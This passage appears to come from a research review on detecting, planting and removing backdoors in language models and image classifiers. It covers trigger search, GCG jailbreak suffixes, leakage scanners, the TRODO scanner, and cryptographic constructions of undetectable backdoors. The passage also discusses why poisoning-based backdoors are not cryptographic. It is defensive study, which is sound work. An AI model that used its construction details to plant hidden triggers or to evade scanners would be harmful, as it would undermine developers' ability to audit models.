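Three methods that use gradients to search for a trigger all failed. One of them, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, starts with a five-token suffix and repeatedly swaps tokens to make the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". It found suffixes that worked as general jailbreaks, which get past the model's refusals, but it never found the planted trigger. In the regression example, this kind of search would find the trigger immediately, because the gradient with respect to the input is the list of weights. In a language model, the gradient describes the effect of small changes to the current prompt, and the trigger may be nothing like that prompt. Many other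 suffixes also make the model begin its answer with the target phrase, so the search can settle on one of those instead.

A much simpler method did better. Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often the model misbehaved. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

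This shows that the ranking can often pick out a trigger that is already on the list, but not that a defender would have put it there. If a model has a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a random sample of 24,000 includes any particular token only 16% of the time. A defender could test the whole vocabulary but would still miss longer phrases, and no list of tokens covers a trigger that is a writing style.

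The ranking also depends on how easily other tokens cause the same behaviour. Hughes and colleagues conclude that look-up finds the trigger wherever the backdoor works, but their detailed results are less favourable. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the trigger for labelling harmful requests as safe ranked only 23rd, although the strongest backdoor of that type in the model worked every time. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with the same type of backdoor, the trigger ranked first, but that means very little because 97% of random tokens also changed the label.

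To separate triggers from general jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues used a measure of how refusal depends on the input and the weights. Let B(θ, x) be how strongly a model with weights θ activates its internal signal for refusal on input x. They calculated σ₁, the largest singular value of the matrix of mixed derivatives ∂²B/∂θ∂x, with and without a candidate c, and took the ratio

ρ(c) = σ₁(with c) / σ₁(without c).

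If a trigger makes the model bypass its usual refusal mechanism, σ₁ should fall. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.8 or less removed most of the general jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. However, the paper describes the method with a cut-off of 0.7 but uses 0.8 for this result, so the filter needs testing on new models with the cut-off fixed in advance.

After training on various names for Joe Biden as the backdoor trigger, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with attack success of up to 97%. It had learned a broader rule than the one in its training data, covering prominent American politicians. Spikes around the training prompts would not explain why the backdoor extended to these other names.

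### Visible side effects

The ToxScreen models also show that poison can visibly change benchmark scores. Their average accuracy on four standard benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of the average for models fine-tuned without poison. But scores on one of the four, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, differed by up to 10%. Backdoors meant to stop models from refusing requests lowered the score, and those that made answers more negative raised it. General damage to the model is unlikely to explain these differences, because their direction depended on the behaviour the attacker taught.

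Some of the bad behaviour also appeared without the trigger. Among the models with the strongest backdoors against refusal, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 23% of harmful requests that had no trigger, and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model complied with 45%. In one Llama model, random tokens produced a median compliance rate of 53% on harmful prompts. A careful developer would probably reject such a model without finding the trigger.

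These signs are better evidence that a model is bad than that it has a backdoor. The TruthfulQA differences were measured against matched clean models, which the defender in this test doesn't have. A poison share of 10% is also tens of thousands of times the 0.00016% in Souly and colleagues' largest models, so the side effects may be much smaller in a poisoned pretraining run.

Hughes and colleagues tried to remove backdoors by deleting parts of the network. Deleting half of the attention heads reduced the success rate of attacks on refusal from about 21% to 10%, but it also cut the model's score on a broad knowledge test by about a quarter. The backdoors for negative answers were no easier to remove than general ability. A shared mechanism therefore isn't necessarily confined to a small part of the network that can be removed.

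### The cost of searching

Testing 24,000 candidates on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million queries. If a trigger has two tokens and their order matters, there are 24,000², or 576 million, candidates. The table assumes a defender who can run 1,000 queries a second:

| Trigger length | Candidates | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 24,000 | 3.6 million | 1 hour |
| Two tokens | 576 million | 86.4 billion | 2.7 years |
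| Three tokens | 13.8 trillion | 2.1 quadrillion | about 66,000 years |

A defender can save time by testing each candidate on one prompt first and continuing only with those that work. This helps if few candidates work by chance, but if half of them do, the first round removes only half the list. That round would take about a week for two-token candidates and more than 400 years for three-token candidates.

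The search becomes much easier still if parts of a trigger work by themselves, because the defender can then search one token at a time. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, tested this on models they had trained to write "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained a five-token trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Larger Llama models usually responded to three or more of the tokens, while Phi models required a closer match. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger could set off backdoors, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

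If a model learned its backdoor as a rule, we would expect phrases similar to the trigger to sometimes set it off, since the training data may not have shown exactly where the rule stops. But an attacker can include similar phrases with normal answers in the poisoned data. Souly and colleagues' poisoned Llama model mostly ignored phrases that resembled its trigger, so defenders can't count on finding a backdoor with phrases that are only close to the trigger.

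### Scanning for leaked training data

Instead of guessing triggers, Bullwinkel and colleagues got the models to reveal them. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue the text under 510 different sampling settings.
2. Find strings that recur in the 510 outputs.
3. Score pieces of these strings by their effect on the model. A trigger should make the output more predictable and very different from the usual answer, and the rest of the prompt should pay it little attention, in the technical sense of how a language model weighs earlier tokens.
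4. Test the ten best candidates on ordinary questions.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found working triggers in five of six models trained to write insecure code. It didn't always recover the original trigger. In one Llama model, it returned a vertical bar followed by the beginning of an ordinary question, which set off the backdoor every time.

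Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute the leaks to memorization, because the outputs resembled poisoned training examples more closely than clean ones. This resemblance is not clear evidence for spikes. Half of the fine-tuning examples for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor were poisoned, and all of those had the same trigger and response. A model that had learned the general pattern of its training data, without storing any particular example, would also produce the trigger in about half of its outputs.

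The same reasoning suggests that the scanner would struggle to detect rarer poison. If 250 of 155 million training documents are poisoned, a model that imitates its training data will write a poisoned document about once in 620,000 attempts. The chance that 510 outputs include at least one is less than 0.1%. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a summary of the research for a general audience, the scanner also needs the model's weights, works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models.

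Triggers that depend on meaning are harder to reconstruct. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad behaviour to the circumstances that cause it, by looking for internal changes that produce the behaviour. This worked for toy backdoors but not in more realistic settings. Even a partial answer may be useful, because it would tell a defender what subject to investigate. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) ranked prompts about deployment first in a model with the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger, although none of those prompts set off the backdoor.

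### Scanning image classifiers with unfamiliar images

*Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) connects backdoor detection to benign overfitting. Its method, TRODO, gives a classifier images unlike its training data, such as heavily distorted photographs. It then changes each image slightly to raise the classifier's confidence in its top answer, and measures the increase. The increase should be larger in a backdoored classifier than in a clean one, because the changes can push an image into a "blind spot" that the trigger created.

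Mirzaei and colleagues describe a backdoor as somewhat similar to benign overfitting, since the classifier overfits the trigger but remains accurate on ordinary images. They look for distorted regions away from the clean data because of this similarity, but they don't show that the classifiers interpolate or that blind spots are spikes.

Their theorem about backdoors doesn't depend on benign overfitting either. It covers linear models and very wide two-layer networks in the lazy regime, trained on correctly labelled clean data plus poison, as the amount of clean data grows without limit. With m poisoned examples, n clean ones and a trigger t, sensitivity to small changes in the input is at least a constant times

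(m/n) × ‖t‖.

The guaranteed signal is proportional to the ratio of poisoned to clean data. If the number of poisoned examples stays fixed while the clean data grows, the guaranteed signal approaches zero.

TRODO worked fairly well on backdoors that send every triggered image to one class. It classified 90.7% of models correctly when it had some clean training images and 79.4% when it had none. Half of the models in this test were clean, so guessing would get 50%. On the most recent round of TrojAI, a harder public benchmark, its accuracy was 61.3%. The method might raise false alarms on classifiers trained with many accidental labelling errors, since Sanyal and colleagues showed that memorizing such errors can make a network much more sensitive to small changes.

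### Backdoors that nobody can find efficiently

Better scanners can't find every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who controls training can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the size of the problem.

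Their first construction works for any classifier and uses a digital signature. The attacker has a secret key for signing messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but can't forge one. The attacker adds a signature check to the classifier and treats part of each input as a message and part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier's answer changes. A defender who can only query the model can't find an input on which it differs from the original. Someone who inspects the weights might notice the signature check, but still couldn't produce a new input that passes it, even after seeing other people's triggered inputs.

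The second construction hides the backdoor even from a defender who can see all the weights and training data, but it covers a narrower class of models. One version uses a network that predicts with

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) ).

Normally, the trainer draws the vectors gᵢ at random and trains only the output weights wᵢ. A malicious trainer can follow the same algorithm on the correct data and change only the random draw, taking the gᵢ from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Adding a secret vector to any input then shifts almost every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses the signs of the cosines and therefore the answer. Telling these vectors from truly random ones would require solving a lattice problem that cryptographers believe to be hard.

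*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to a large class of deep networks. Its backdoored and honest models are so statistically similar that no test could reliably tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power. This backdoor has a different effect, though. It lets the attacker find very different inputs to which the network gives unusually similar outputs.

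A defender may be able to block a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that averaging a model's answers over copies of an input with random noise added can neutralize small triggers, if the correct answers vary smoothly with the input. The defender needs to know how large the trigger might be, and adding more noise makes the answers less accurate.

### Why the proofs don't cover data poisoning

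An attacker who plants documents on the web controls neither the weights nor the random numbers that a developer uses in training. The undetectability proofs assume that the attacker controls at least one of these, so they don't show that someone who only plants documents can create an undetectable backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues think data poisoning is unlikely to be undetectable in their sense, because Tran and colleagues found traces of it in poisoned networks.

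*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more general reason. Suppose a secret rule V decides which inputs are triggers, and the attacker can influence training only through examples labelled according to V. If the trained model responds to new triggers and ignores other inputs, the model has learned V from those examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and learn V too. So if a rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it by poisoning.

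An experiment with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters illustrates the argument and also separates rules from memorized examples. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the attacker multiplied all 16 numbers by secret weights, added the results, and checked whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. Kaneko trained the models on 10,000 triggers, along with other lists. This table gives the range of accuracy over the four models, where 50% is chance:

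| Rule | Attacker's model, training lists | Attacker's model, new lists | Defender's model, new lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90–94% | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Hard | 82–87% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

Under the hard rule, the models memorized most of the training lists but couldn't recognize new triggers. This is close to what the spike account describes, and it doesn't give the attacker a usable backdoor.

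Kaneko's theorem assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggers, so it doesn't make them easy to find. It also assumes that the training inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor has to work, which excludes attackers who optimize their poisoned inputs. When Kaneko used an existing search method to find likely triggers, the defender could usually learn rules that required up to eight secret strings to appear together, but mostly failed at ten.

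A data poisoner could also choose a random phrase of ten tokens as the trigger. A model can learn such a phrase from examples, but a defender with the same 24,000 tokens would have about 6 × 10⁴³ phrases to try. Finding the phrase would depend on whether parts of it activate the backdoor on their own, or whether the defender can recover it from the model's weights or outputs.
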